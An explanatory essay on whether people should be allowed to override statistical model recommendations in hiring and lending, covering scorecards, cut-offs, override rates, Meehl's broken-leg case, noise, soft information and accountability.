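# When people should be allowed to override model outputs in hiring and credit decisions

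## How models and people share hiring and credit decisions

Employers and lenders commonly use statistical models to score applicants. A model takes recorded facts about an applicant, such as test answers or loan payment history, and produces a score that estimates how the applicant will turn out as an employee or borrower. The organisation compares the score with a preset cutoff to get a recommendation to accept or reject. Over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). In consumer lending, a score is often the first check on an application, according to the *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US nonprofit FinRegLab drew up with a group of banks. After scoring an application, lenders may add fixed rules or a human assessment.

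An *override* is a human decision on one applicant that departs from the model's recommendation. Studies of hiring and lending policies often call this an *exception*. Whether an organisation should allow overrides depends partly on what goes into the model's score, when a person sees the case, and how much harm a mistaken override does.

### Building a score from past outcomes

To build a credit score, an analyst starts with old accounts that turned out well or badly. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, describes the traditional method in a chapter of its examiners' manual, *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), which still includes text from March 2007. A sample normally includes at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. At lenders that serve borrowers with strong credit, "bad" typically covers payments 90 days or more late and debts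 that the lender has written off. Nobody saw whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the analyst has to make assumptions about them. The analyst looks for characteristics that separate good accounts from bad, narrows perhaps hundreds of them to a few, and assigns points to each possible answer, which add up to an applicant's score. To check the result, the analyst scores accounts held back from the sample and sees whether the bad ones receive riskier scores.

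Some banks have since moved from such scorecards to machine learning, which automatically searches for combinations of facts that predict risk. In FinRegLab's example, a recent late payment on a card the borrower rarely uses may point to much less risk than one on a card in frequent use. As with scorecards, developers fit the model to a fixed batch of past data and leave it unchanged until they release an update. The best-known US credit scores run from 300 to 850, with higher scores meaning lower risk. They rank borrowers more reliably than they predict the odds of default, which change with the economy.

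Hiring scores vary more in what they measure. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that used an online questionnaire to help fill low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test's vendor compared applicants' answers with their later job performance to find the most predictive questions, then rated applicants green (48%), yellow (32%) or red (20%).

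Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from 2018 to 2022 for the vendor pymetrics, which had applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The score, between 0 and 1, therefore measures how closely an applicant resembles people already in the job, which may differ from how well the applicant would do it. A manager who thinks the current staff are a poor guide to what the job needs is objecting to the model's training examples, and so to every score it produces.

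### From score to recommendation

The *cut-off* is the score at which the recommendation changes from reject to accept. A lender sets it by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses. Pymetrics used a cut-off of 0.5, and on average 58.2% of the applicants for a position were recommended. A lender can also use two cut-offs. In one of FinRegLab's examples, the lender approves everyone who scores 700 or above, rejects everyone below 600, and analyzes the rest further.

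People shape the outcome before the model scores any applicant. Someone at the bank decides what counts as a bad account, and a loan officer may enter the applicant's details. In the pymetrics hiring system, the employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees served as examples.

After a model scores applicants, a person may review every case or only some. Recruiters at the firms in Hoffman and colleagues' study saw each applicant's colour rating alongside the interview and résumé, and could hire whomever they preferred. A lender that sets two cutoffs sends a person only the applications that score between them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes another arrangement, in which a yellow flag marks the model's uncertain predictions for a human lender. In hiring, the number of applicants often determines whether a person reviews them all. A pymetrics position drew 2,404 applications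 on average, and Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because a hiring manager was unlikely to look beyond the recommended applicants. Earlier work they cite found that, in smaller pools, employers short-listed applicants from the bottom half of a ranking 18% to 31% of the time.

A person may also review a decision only when a rejected applicant appeals, so the applicant has to notice that something went wrong. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to accept or challenge invented credit decisions. Some decisions contained wrong data about the applicant, and others came from flawed logic. Showing participants an overview of all the data available to the algorithm helped them challenge the flawed logic but made them worse at spotting the wrong data.

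The stage at which a person joins the decision limits which of the model's mistakes they can correct. A recruiter who opens only the recommended files can reject a weak candidate who scored high, but will never see a strong candidate who scored low.

### Overrides on either side of the cut-off

A *low-side override* accepts an applicant who scored below the cut-off. A *high-side override* rejects an applicant who scored at or above it. Suppose the lender with the middle band puts its cut-off at 650. A baker with a score of 640 has banked at the same branch for ten years, and the loan officer, who has watched her get through two bad winters, approves the loan. That is a low-side override. Another applicant scores 690, but the officer learns that his employer is about to close and refuses him, which is a high-side override. (If the lender had set no cut-off inside the band, there would be no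 recommendation to depart from, and both decisions would be ordinary judgement.)

The *override rate* is the share of a model's recommendations that people reverse, calculated separately for applicants below the cut-off and those at or above it. If 300 applicants fall below the cut-off and the lender approves 15 of them, the low-side rate is 5%. If 700 score at or above it and the lender refuses 14, the high-side rate is 2%. The combined rate for all 1,000 applicants, 2.9%, would not show this difference.

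Jobs are limited, so hiring one person usually means passing over another. Hoffman and colleagues therefore count an exception when a manager hires a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. If a recruiter picks a yellow candidate for a call-centre job because she answered a difficult interview question well, that is an exception only if a green candidate was passed over.

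The recruiter gained *soft information* in that interview, which is information that a person picks up from an interview or a relationship and the model does not receive. *Hard information* consists of facts recorded in a form the model can use, such as repayment history or a test score. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, a survey of research in finance, treat the two as ends of a continuum and point out that writing down a number does not make information hard. A loan officer can rate a borrower's honesty at 3, but the rating is of little use to a colleague who has a different idea of a 3. The officer also cannot fully document the borrower's honesty for others to check, as they can check repayment in payment records.

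Bank examiners sort overrides by the reason for them. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), another chapter with text from 2007, lists informational overrides, where management learns something the scoring left out; policy overrides, where management has set a special rule for a type of application; and intuitional overrides, where management relies on judgement instead of the model. The baker's loan could count as informational or intuitional, depending on how much of what they saw the officer records in the file.

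### Changing the input, the cut-off or the model

An override changes the decision on one person but not the score. Organisations can get a different result in other ways, and they sometimes use one of those when an override would be more honest, or an override when one of those would be.

If a credit report wrongly lists a missed payment, the remedy is to correct the report and run the model again. This is not an override, because the new recommendation still comes from the model. But loan officers can also manipulate inputs to get the result they want, and a bank that counts only overrides will not detect it. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) examined almost 250,000 retail loan applications and found that officers with volume-based pay manipulated ratings that used only hard information. An earlier version of the study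 describes officers running an application through the system several times to get it over the cut-off, and reports that loans with more trials were more likely to default.

Moving the cut-off changes the recommendation for everyone who scored between the old line and the new one. The FDIC calls it one of the most common and often the easiest adjustments when losses drift from their target. Overrides can have the same effect without anyone deciding on it: a branch that approves nearly every applicant between 630 and 650 has in practice moved its cut-off to 630. Frequent overrides suggest a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's own policies, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process*. Inconsistent ones carry a legal risk as well, since they may amount to *disparate treatment*, the term in US law for treating people differently because of a protected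 trait such as race. (*Disparate impact* is the use of a neutral practice that unjustifiably harms a protected group.)

Changing the model affects every later applicant. If a bank expected one in 20 borrowers at a given score to default and five in 20 do, approving or refusing applicants one at a time is a poor way to correct the error. The bank can instead recalibrate the model, by correcting the default rate attached to each score, or rebuild it on newer data. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also mentions overlays, which are adjustments a bank makes to a model's output.

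### The break-even test

If a model gets 800 of 1,000 applications right and a reviewer reverses 100 of its recommendations, each right reversal corrects a model error and adds one correct decision, while each wrong reversal removes one. If 60 of the reversals are right, the total number of correct decisions rises to 820. If only 40 are right, it falls to 780. In general, with *R* reversals of which a share *q* are right, the total changes by *R*(2*q* − 1), so the reviewer breaks even when half the reversals are right.

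The model is wrong in only 200 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who overrode 100 cases at random would be right about 20 times and wrong about 80 times, reducing the total number of correct decisions from 800 to about 740. To break even, the reviewer has to choose cases in which the model is wrong half the time, which is two and a half times its overall error rate.

Reviewers can miss that mark for different reasons. *Noise*, unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases, makes their choices more like the lottery. *Algorithm aversion*, rejecting a model's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement, leads to too many reversals. With *automation bias*, reviewers accept outputs without the scrutiny that would have revealed errors, so some of the 200 mistakes go uncorrected.

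The count also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which in lending they are not. Suppose a good loan earns 500 and a default loses 4,500. If *p* is the chance of default, the expected gain from approval is 500(1 − *p*) − 4,500*p*, or 500 − 5,000*p*. Approval pays only when *p* is below 10%. The two sides of the cut-off now come apart:

| 100 reversals | Change in right decisions | Change in profit |
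|---|---|---|
| Low-side: 60 repay, 40 default | +20 | −150,000 |
| Low-side: 85 repay, 15 default | +70 | −25,000 |
| Low-side: 90 repay, 10 default | +80 | 0 |
| High-side: 40 would have defaulted, 60 repaid | −20 | +150,000 |
| High-side: 10 would have defaulted, 90 repaid | −80 | 0 |

A loan officer whose low-side overrides repay 85% of the time may feel vindicated, but the bank still loses money on those loans. A colleague who refuses 100 applicants the model approved can be wrong about 90 of them without costing the bank anything, although those 90 people go without a loan they would have repaid. The high-side rows are also hard to fill in from real records because outcomes exist only for applicants the organisation hired or funded, a problem known as *selective labels*.

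In hiring, the value of an override depends on who else could be hired. Among workers in Hoffman and colleagues' data who had already left, those the hiring test rated green, its highest rating, had stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow. If the firm cares about length of stay, a manager who picks a yellow candidate over a green one needs to have seen something in the interview that suggests the candidate will stay at least 12 days longer than the rating predicts.

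### The question and three positions

An override policy sets out when a manager or loan officer may go against the score, on what grounds, and with what record. Such a policy is difficult to write because a good override and a bad one can look the same from outside. In a scenario from *Unequal Uncertainty*, the model predicts with some uncertainty that an applicant is a low risk, and the lender refuses the loan anyway. The lender may have information that the model did not consider, or may be acting on prejudice.

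One position is that people should choose the data, set the cut-off and fix the model when it performs badly, but should not reverse its recommendation on an individual. Someone who disagrees with a result can correct a wrong input or press for a change that applies to everyone.

In another arrangement, a manager or loan officer makes the final decision and is accountable for it. They treat the model's score as one piece of evidence among several, alongside the interview or the account history.

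Under the third (limited exceptions with recorded reasons), the model's recommendation stands unless an authorised person departs from it on grounds the organisation set in advance. That person records the reason at the time, and the organisation limits the number of exceptions and tracks their outcomes.

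## The case for following the model

In 2018 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told a conference in New York that an organisation can combine people and machines "provided that machines have the last word". According to MIT Sloan's *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?* (2018), his reason was that people who are allowed to override an algorithm do so too often, based on biased and noisy impressions. Psychologists had been making a version of this argument since the 1950s, when the algorithms were sums a clerk could do on paper.

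### Clinical and statistical prediction

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked how best to combine facts about a person after they have been collected. The statistical method uses an equation or table to turn the facts into a probability, while in the clinical method a person weighs them in their head. Either method can use facts from any source, so an equation can include an interviewer's rating and a clinician can consider a test score.

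The earliest comparison Grove and Meehl knew of when they reviewed the field in 1996 set psychiatrists' parole predictions against a simple tally of 21 favourable factors. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting successes and much worse at predicting failures, and they left a sizeable share of cases undecided. A lender that loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan would care most about predicting failures.

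In 1954 Meehl had about 20 studies comparing clinicians with formulas. By 1996 he could point to 136, of which no more than 5% favoured the clinician, according to a later preface quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so a large share were close to ties. *Noise*, an article for managers (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), counts ties as wins for the formula because it costs less. Cost is a weaker reason to make a loan officer follow the formula when the officer is already on the payroll and talking to the applicant anyway.

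Anyone who wants to depart from a group's statistics when judging one person needs some fact that sets that person apart from the rest of the group. Some psychologists thought it was a mistake to compare human judgment with statistical prediction at all. Gordon Allport, who studied personality, objected in the 1940s that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. He may be right, but departing from the 80% would still require such a fact.

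### The broken leg

In Meehl's best-known example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If somebody then learns that the professor has just broken his leg, nobody sensible would stick with 90%. In a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, Meehl asked what to do when the formula and his own judgment disagree. He would follow his own judgment if the case was as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom.

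The professor's broken leg is a good reason to depart from the formula because anyone can check it, and it settles the matter almost by itself, without a theory about his character. The formula may leave out broken legs only because they are so rare that the sample used to build it contained none.

Kahneman gives a similar example from banking, in which the computer approves a loan and an employee notices that the borrower has a past arrest for fraud. The applicant whose employer is about to close is nearly the same kind of case, if the loan officer has the news from a reliable source. The call-centre candidate who handled a difficult interview question well is different because candidates answer interview questions every day. The firm could score the answers, check whether they predict anything, and add them to the model if they do.

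Real broken legs are worth acting on, but a reviewer can easily lose more accuracy by acting on imaginary ones. Suppose again that the model is right about 800 of 1,000 applicants, and that five of its 200 mistakes are broken legs. A reviewer who reverses only those five decisions raises the total to 805. If the reviewer also reverses 50 others because of facts that seem decisive but have no bearing on the outcome, about 10 of those reversals will be right by luck, since the model was wrong about roughly a fifth of those files anyway, and 40 will be wrong. The total falls to about 775. With *n* false sightings, the change from the model's 800 is 5 + 0.2*n* − 0.8*n*, or 5 − 0.6*n*, so even a reviewer who catches every real broken leg does worse than the model after nine false sightings in nearly 1,000 files.

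In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) gave some reasons why people may overrate their own predictions. People remember the exceptions that succeeded, such as the acquaintance with an IQ of "only 130" who still earned an advanced degree in psychology. A prediction can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. A waiter who expects a poor tip gives poor service and gets the poor tip. Similarly, a manager who hires someone as an exception to the model and then coaches her can't easily tell whether her success was due to the manager's judgment or the coaching. Dawes suggested that clinicians write down their predictions in advance, so that they would recall their failures as easily as their successes.

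Dawes saw people hold formulas to a harsher standard than they held clinicians. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor dropped a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although neither he nor the formula's inventor knew of any clinician who did better.

Even Kahneman and colleagues accept the broken-leg exception and would let managers override the algorithm in clear-cut cases.

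### Why even crude rules beat judges

A *linear model* multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results, much as a credit scorecard adds up points. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past outcomes. Most of Dawes's paper is about the stranger finding that such a model still beats people when nobody has chosen its weights well.

One of Dawes's cases was graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon, where faculty later rated 111 of the students. The admissions committee's ratings, which Dawes could use for only 23 students, had a correlation of .19 with those later ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. A formula with three inputs (a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college) reached .38 when he tested it on students whose results had not been used to set its weights. When he put the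 three inputs on a common scale and weighted them equally, the correlation rose to .48.

Dawes's equal-weight rule for marriages subtracts a couple's rate of fighting from their rate of lovemaking. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) recounts how it correctly classified 40 of 42 couples as happy or unhappy.

Dawes and a colleague went further, using five data sets to compare judges with formulas that imitated how each judge usually weighed the facts. They also drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each task, fixing only the direction of each weight so that higher grades, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. The figures below are average correlations with the true answer.

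| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, by clinical psychologists | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Illinois students' grades, by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Illinois students' grades, by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon, by the admissions committee | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
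| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

A model of a judge outperforms the judge because it applies the judge's own policy the same way every time. Models with random weights do about as well as models that imitate judges, which suggests that the judges' particular weights reflected little expertise. The judges did know which facts mattered and in which direction, and every model in the table relies on that human knowledge.

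Dawes thought people were good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. One applicant might have a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another 680 and 3.7. Few people choosing between them know how widely scores and grades vary or how well each predicts success. Dawes cited a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, in which expert doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. A formula based on the doctors' coded features predicted how long patients survived, but their severity ratings did not.

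In one study Dawes discussed, 43 bank loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, and only nine officers did better. Dawes may have overstated the ratio's accuracy by choosing it after the results were known, but other researchers' linear models were about 78% accurate on new cases.

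An admissions formula's predictions correlated .4 with students' later ratings, while the admissions committee's correlated .2. A dean dismissed the formula anyway, saying, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the dean was assuming some other method could predict the rest of a student's future. Managers make the same assumption when they treat a model's mistakes as evidence that they would have avoided those mistakes themselves.

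### Evidence from hiring and admissions

Many of Dawes's examples came from clinics and graduate schools. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students. Each study used both a formula and expert judgement to predict the same outcome. The researchers matched the information available to the formula and the expert as closely as they could, and excluded comparisons in which the formula had information the expert lacked. In many cases the expert had more information than the formula.

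The formulas' predictions had an average correlation of .44 with job performance, and the experts' had .28. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so the formulas accounted for about 19% of the variation in performance and the experts about 8%. The .44 applies to an employer that has refined the formula's weights over time. An employer that fits the weights to one group of workers and applies them to the next should expect about .40, still well above the experts' .28.

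The other results were more mixed. The formulas led by .42 to .36 in predicting promotion, but that lead disappeared under the stricter estimate, as did a tiny lead in academic outcomes other than grades. They led by .31 to .16 in predicting performance in job training, based on two samples totaling 188 people. The nine job-performance samples date from 1974 to 2003, and most of the experts were assessors who rated candidates on tests and exercises. A shop manager hiring for her own team may do better or worse than those experts.

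Kuncel and colleagues also draw on earlier research into what experts add to a formula. Researchers remove from an expert's ratings everything that a formula could have reproduced from the same facts, then check whether what is left correlates with the part of the outcome that the formula missed. The correlation is typically zero or very small. If so, a recruiter who gives one candidate's work history extra weight because of a hunch from the interview is mostly adding inconsistency.

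### Noise

Inconsistent judgement costs companies money even when nobody is biased. In 2015 Kahneman had 48 underwriters at a large insurance company each price the same set of cases, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise*. Executives expected the prices to differ by about 10%. The typical difference between two underwriters was 55% of their average price, as when one sets a premium of $9,500 and the other sets $16,700. Among the company's claims adjusters, the typical difference was 43%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, a review of *Noise*, the 2021 book by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. The three also asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgements, and the median answer was again 10%.

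Experience does not seem to make professionals agree more. In the 2016 article, Kahneman and colleagues reported average differences of 48% and 60% among professionals at two financial firms. Those with at least five years in the job differed by 46% and 62%. Kahneman and colleagues think long practice produces agreement only where feedback is quick and clear, as in chess. Loan officers may wait years to learn how an approved loan turned out, and they almost never hear what became of an applicant they refused.

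An underwriter loses the customer by charging too much and loses money on the policy by charging too little, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel out. One of the firms in the article lost a longtime customer who had accidentally sent the same file to two offices and received very different quotes.

A rule with a known bias can be much more accurate than people who are right on average but inconsistent. Statisticians often measure accuracy by the average squared error, which equals the square of the average error (the bias) plus the variance of the errors around that average (the noise). Suppose a rule overstates every applicant's chance of default by 3 percentage points, while a team of loan officers is right on average but their estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 8 points. The rule's average squared error is 9, and the officers' is 64.

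These audits measured people who priced each case from scratch. Underwriters who all start from the same score, and have to justify any move away from it, would probably disagree less. Overrides would bring back some of the noise, but the audits did not measure how much.

### Treating like cases alike

Noise also looks unfair to the people being judged. In Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a digest of the book, Sibony and Sunstein describe a study of criminal sentences that averaged seven years, in which two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years. They suggest that noise on this scale could violate equal treatment under the law. According to The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, courts and insurers are meant to speak with "one voice". Borrowers do not choose their loan officer, and two people with identical records have a fair complaint if only one gets a loan because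 different officers reviewed their files.

Dawes overheard a young woman complain that a university had rejected her on mere numbers, without even an interview. He answered that her grades recorded three and a half years of behaviour, and he doubted that a half-hour interview would be fairer. He also argued that making an exception for someone with a low score and a special talent would mean rejecting someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody had looked for. The rejected applicant never learns about the exception and cannot argue against it.

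Overriding the model for one applicant can be unfair to others, most clearly where places are limited, as in hiring, because choosing one person means rejecting another. A bank with money to lend can approve a baker who scored 640 without refusing anyone else, but the other applicants refused at 640 still have a grievance. They have the same score as the baker, and the loan officer thinks she is different because he has seen her get through two bad winters. Some of the others may have done the same without a loan officer knowing about it.

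### When the person has more information

Much of the evidence for formulas applies only when the formula and the expert use the same information. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout argue that formulas are at least as reliable as experts under that condition, a principle they call the Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling. Dawes likewise claimed only that he could find no study in which people did better than formulas using the same codable facts. But a loan officer who wants to override a score usually claims to know something that the model does not, rather than to be better at adding up payment histories.

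Many of the experts in Kuncel and colleagues' samples had more information than the formula and still predicted job performance less well. Extra information may matter more in other settings. Aegisdottir (2006) pooled 67 studies and found formulas 13% more accurate in the most stringent set, but the result varied with how much information each side had.

A defender of the model can also ask the officer to record the information for the model to use, as the doctors did when they coded the biopsies. If the interview matters, the recruiter can rate it and the formula can include the rating. This is probably the best answer for anything people observe routinely, though it works less well when officers apply the rating scale differently from one another or adjust the inputs to get a loan approved.

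The larger gap in the evidence is that these studies mostly compare two ways of making predictions about everyone, whereas an override policy lets people see the model's score and depart from it in a few cases. An officer could be less accurate than the model across 1,000 applications and still be right about the 20 where she overrides it. Hoffman and colleagues' records of managers who hired against the test's recommendations, and Jansen, Nguyen and Shams's comparison of human and automated loan underwriting, come closer to how employers and lenders work.

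### When the rule is consistently wrong

A model repeats the same mistake in every similar case. Because loan officers' judgments vary, a good applicant who is wrongly refused at one branch may be approved at another, but if every branch uses the same model, they will all refuse her and everyone like her. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, warns that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if its inputs or the outcome it predicts reflect past discrimination. A hiring model that selects applicants who resemble the current staff could do this without anyone intending it.

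In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony calls algorithmic bias a very serious problem, but his remedy is to make sure the algorithm is not biased, and he sees no reason to reject algorithms altogether. An override, after all, helps only applicants whose officer happens to notice the bias and sympathise.

Kuncel and colleagues also argue that when conditions change and the best weights shift, a linear model keeps most of its accuracy unless a fact that used to count in someone's favour starts to count against them. They know of no case where that has happened. But they measure accuracy by correlation, which depends on ranking people correctly. A correct ranking may be enough for an employer with ten jobs to fill, but a lender with a fixed cut-off also needs the default rate at each score to stay roughly the same. A recession can double that rate without changing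 the ranking.

Kahneman and colleagues want people to monitor algorithms and adjust them when the population of cases changes. A bank needs loan outcomes to do that, and loans take time to go bad. The first person to suspect a fault may be a loan officer who keeps seeing sound businesses score 640. Under a strict rule against overrides, she can report her suspicion but must keep refusing those businesses until somebody changes the model.

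## The case for giving a person the last word

A loan officer who has to refuse a business she believes is sound might reasonably ask for the power to approve the loan. People who would give her that power have four main reasons: she may have information the model lacks, the applicant deserves a judgement on their own case, somebody has to answer for the decision, and one model used everywhere makes the same mistake everywhere. People often confuse these reasons, but some call for an override and others for a corrected record, an appeal or a better model.

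### Information that does not travel

A payment record means the same thing at head office as at the branch that collected it, so one person can gather the facts and someone else, or a model, can decide. Soft information, such as an officer's rating of a borrower's honesty, loses much of its meaning when the officer passes it on. A bank that wants to use what its officers learn therefore has to give them some say over the cases they learned about. Without that say, officers also have little reason to visit borrowers and learn about them.

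The further an applicant is from the cut-off, the stronger the evidence an officer needs to override the model. The lender discussed earlier makes money only on loans whose chance of default is below 10%, or odds of 0.111. If 12% of applicants who score 640 would default, their odds are 0.136. By Bayes' rule, learning a fact about an applicant multiplies the odds of default by the share of defaulters for whom it is true, divided by the share of repayers for whom it is true. At 640, a fact about 1.23 times as common among repayers as among defaulters is therefore enough to justify the loan. If 60% of the repayers at that score had come through hard times like the baker's, and only 30% of the defaulters had, her chance of default falls to about 6%.

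Far below the cut-off, where 30% of applicants default, the fact would have to be nearly four times as common among repayers as among defaulters. Few impressions of a person's character can be that informative, so soft information supports overrides much better just below the cut-off than far below it.

The comparison has to be between people with the same score. The baker's two bad winters probably affected her payment record, so the officer who gives her credit for surviving them may be counting something already reflected in her score.

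Recording what the officer knows for the model to use does not always work. A fact may turn up only once in 5,000 files, or stop being reliable when it starts to earn points. Once a long relationship with the branch adds 15 points, an officer paid by loan volume will find that many of her customers have long relationships with the branch. (She could abuse a power to override in the same way, which is a reason to watch how she uses it.)

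This argument supports overrides more directly than the other three, but only overrides by people who have soft information. A reviewer at head office who reads the same file the model scored has none to add. Lenders can tell only from repayment records whether officers' impressions are as informative as in the baker's example.

### Judging a person or a class

Some people would object to a score even if it predicted repayment better than any loan officer. They think applicants are owed a judgement on their own case, whereas a score treats them as members of a class. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, calls this idea individual justice. He traces it to Aristotle, who thought nobody can pronounce rightly on human behaviour in general terms. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case.

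The objection also applies to more detailed models. Adding features makes each group of people with the same recorded features smaller, but the model still gives everyone in a group the same result, based on how earlier people with those features turned out. Binns points out that individual fairness, a computer science measure that requires a model to treat similar people similarly, also relies on generalisation. In his account, one reason to keep a person involved is that they can look at information the model leaves out and consider mitigating circumstances.

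But the loan officer also generalises. She trusts the baker because she believes, from her experience with other borrowers, that people who get through two bad winters tend to repay. If she had no idea what such people tend to do, she could infer nothing about the loan from the winters. She can use more facts to put the baker in a smaller class, but then the argument for letting her decide again rests on soft information.

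Mitigating circumstances may matter even when they don't help predict repayment. Suppose an applicant missed payments while nursing her dying husband. If people in her position repay better than their scores suggest, the loan officer has useful information. If they don't, approving the loan is a kindness at the bank's expense, and another widow may miss out on that kindness because she didn't think to mention her husband. A bank that wants to be kind to bereaved applicants can adopt a policy that covers all of them.

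Binns gives the example of two people who get the same exam mark, though one took the exam in her second language and may well be more able. A recruiter could make an exception for her, but the employer would do better to adjust the marks of everyone who took the exam in a second language, including those whose recruiters never asked about it. The argument from individual justice most strongly supports overrides when a circumstance is so unusual that nobody could have written a rule for it.

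The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts the case for a general right to a human decision, a version of which already exists in European data protection law. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers four possible grounds for the right and finds all four insufficient: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the lack of individual treatment or reasoning in machine decisions, and the wider effects of those decisions on society. He answers the idea that a human decision shows people more respect by arguing that it can be humiliating to be ranked in a hurry by a stranger who may have taken a dislike to you. He would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", with protection for due process, privacy and equality.

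Huq was writing about governments, partly because they can take away a person's liberty or basic income, so the case for a human decision is about as strong there as it is anywhere. If a right to a human decision fails there, it is harder to claim against a bank or a private employer. But Huq also thinks nobody should use a machine where it has nothing suitable to predict, which would rule out hiring scores for jobs with no good measure of performance. A manager filling such a job has a good argument for dropping the score altogether, because overriding it only now and then would leave the other applicants ranked by a nearly meaningless number.

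### Someone to answer for the decision

Huq retells the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because of a faulty automated background check. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Applicants need somebody like that, who will listen to them and can change the result. It is also unfair to blame a loan officer for a refusal she had no power to prevent.

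But Taylor's problem was a false record, so she needed a correction, not an override. Other applicants mainly want an explanation of why they were refused and what they could do about it. Applicants need an override when they accept that the data are right but have good reason to think the result is wrong.

A bank can let a separate reviewer hear appeals without letting every officer depart from the score. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a similar power, which lets a person override an algorithm when errors in the data or unusual facts about the case make it unreliable.

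Appeals can still add to the total number of mistakes. In an example from Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, most of the people who complain about school grades are wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks, and some of them persuade the reviewer to raise the marks. The same could happen with loans. Suppose 50 refused applicants appeal, and 10 of them would have repaid. If a reviewer approves eight of those 10 and 12 of the 40 who would default, the reviewer corrects eight mistakes and makes 12 new ones. The essay recommends reviewing how well the tool performs overall, which also helps people who never appeal.

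Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. Deciding how many good borrowers to turn away to avoid one default is certainly a moral judgement. But a bank makes that judgement when it sets the cut-off score, and whoever set the cut-off should answer for it. A loan officer cannot do much to change that judgement by making exceptions.

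Giving a loan officer the last word could make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Green (2021) warns in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that agencies and vendors can use human oversight to avoid accountability. If an officer signs every refusal, the bank can blame her for a model's bad decisions, and she can say that she was following the model. Although Solove and Matsumi have doubts about automated decisions, they also think people often review algorithmic output badly.

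The need for a hearing does not support high-side overrides, since applicants don't appeal loan approvals. If anything, it counts against such overrides, because an applicant who scored 690 and was turned down on the officer's judgement is owed a fuller explanation than one who scored 590 and was turned down under the ordinary rule.

### When bankers had the final say

People seem to mind being judged by a number. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on how people perceive algorithmic decisions, which found worries about arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity. A more recent experiment tested whether people respond better when a human has the final say.

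In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks to build a machine learning model that produced investment advice. Bankers saw the model's advice and could change it as they saw fit. Their changes affected the kind of advice the bank gave, but its average quality was no worse.

The researchers then approached customers in the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. Each customer made a first choice and then received, at random, the model's advice, the bankers' version, or the bankers' version with no mention of AI. Customers followed the bankers' version more closely than the model's, especially for riskier investments, and were better off as a result.

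The customers were investing in personal loans rather than applying for them, so this was not a credit decision. They were also free to ignore the advice, which an applicant cannot do with a refusal.

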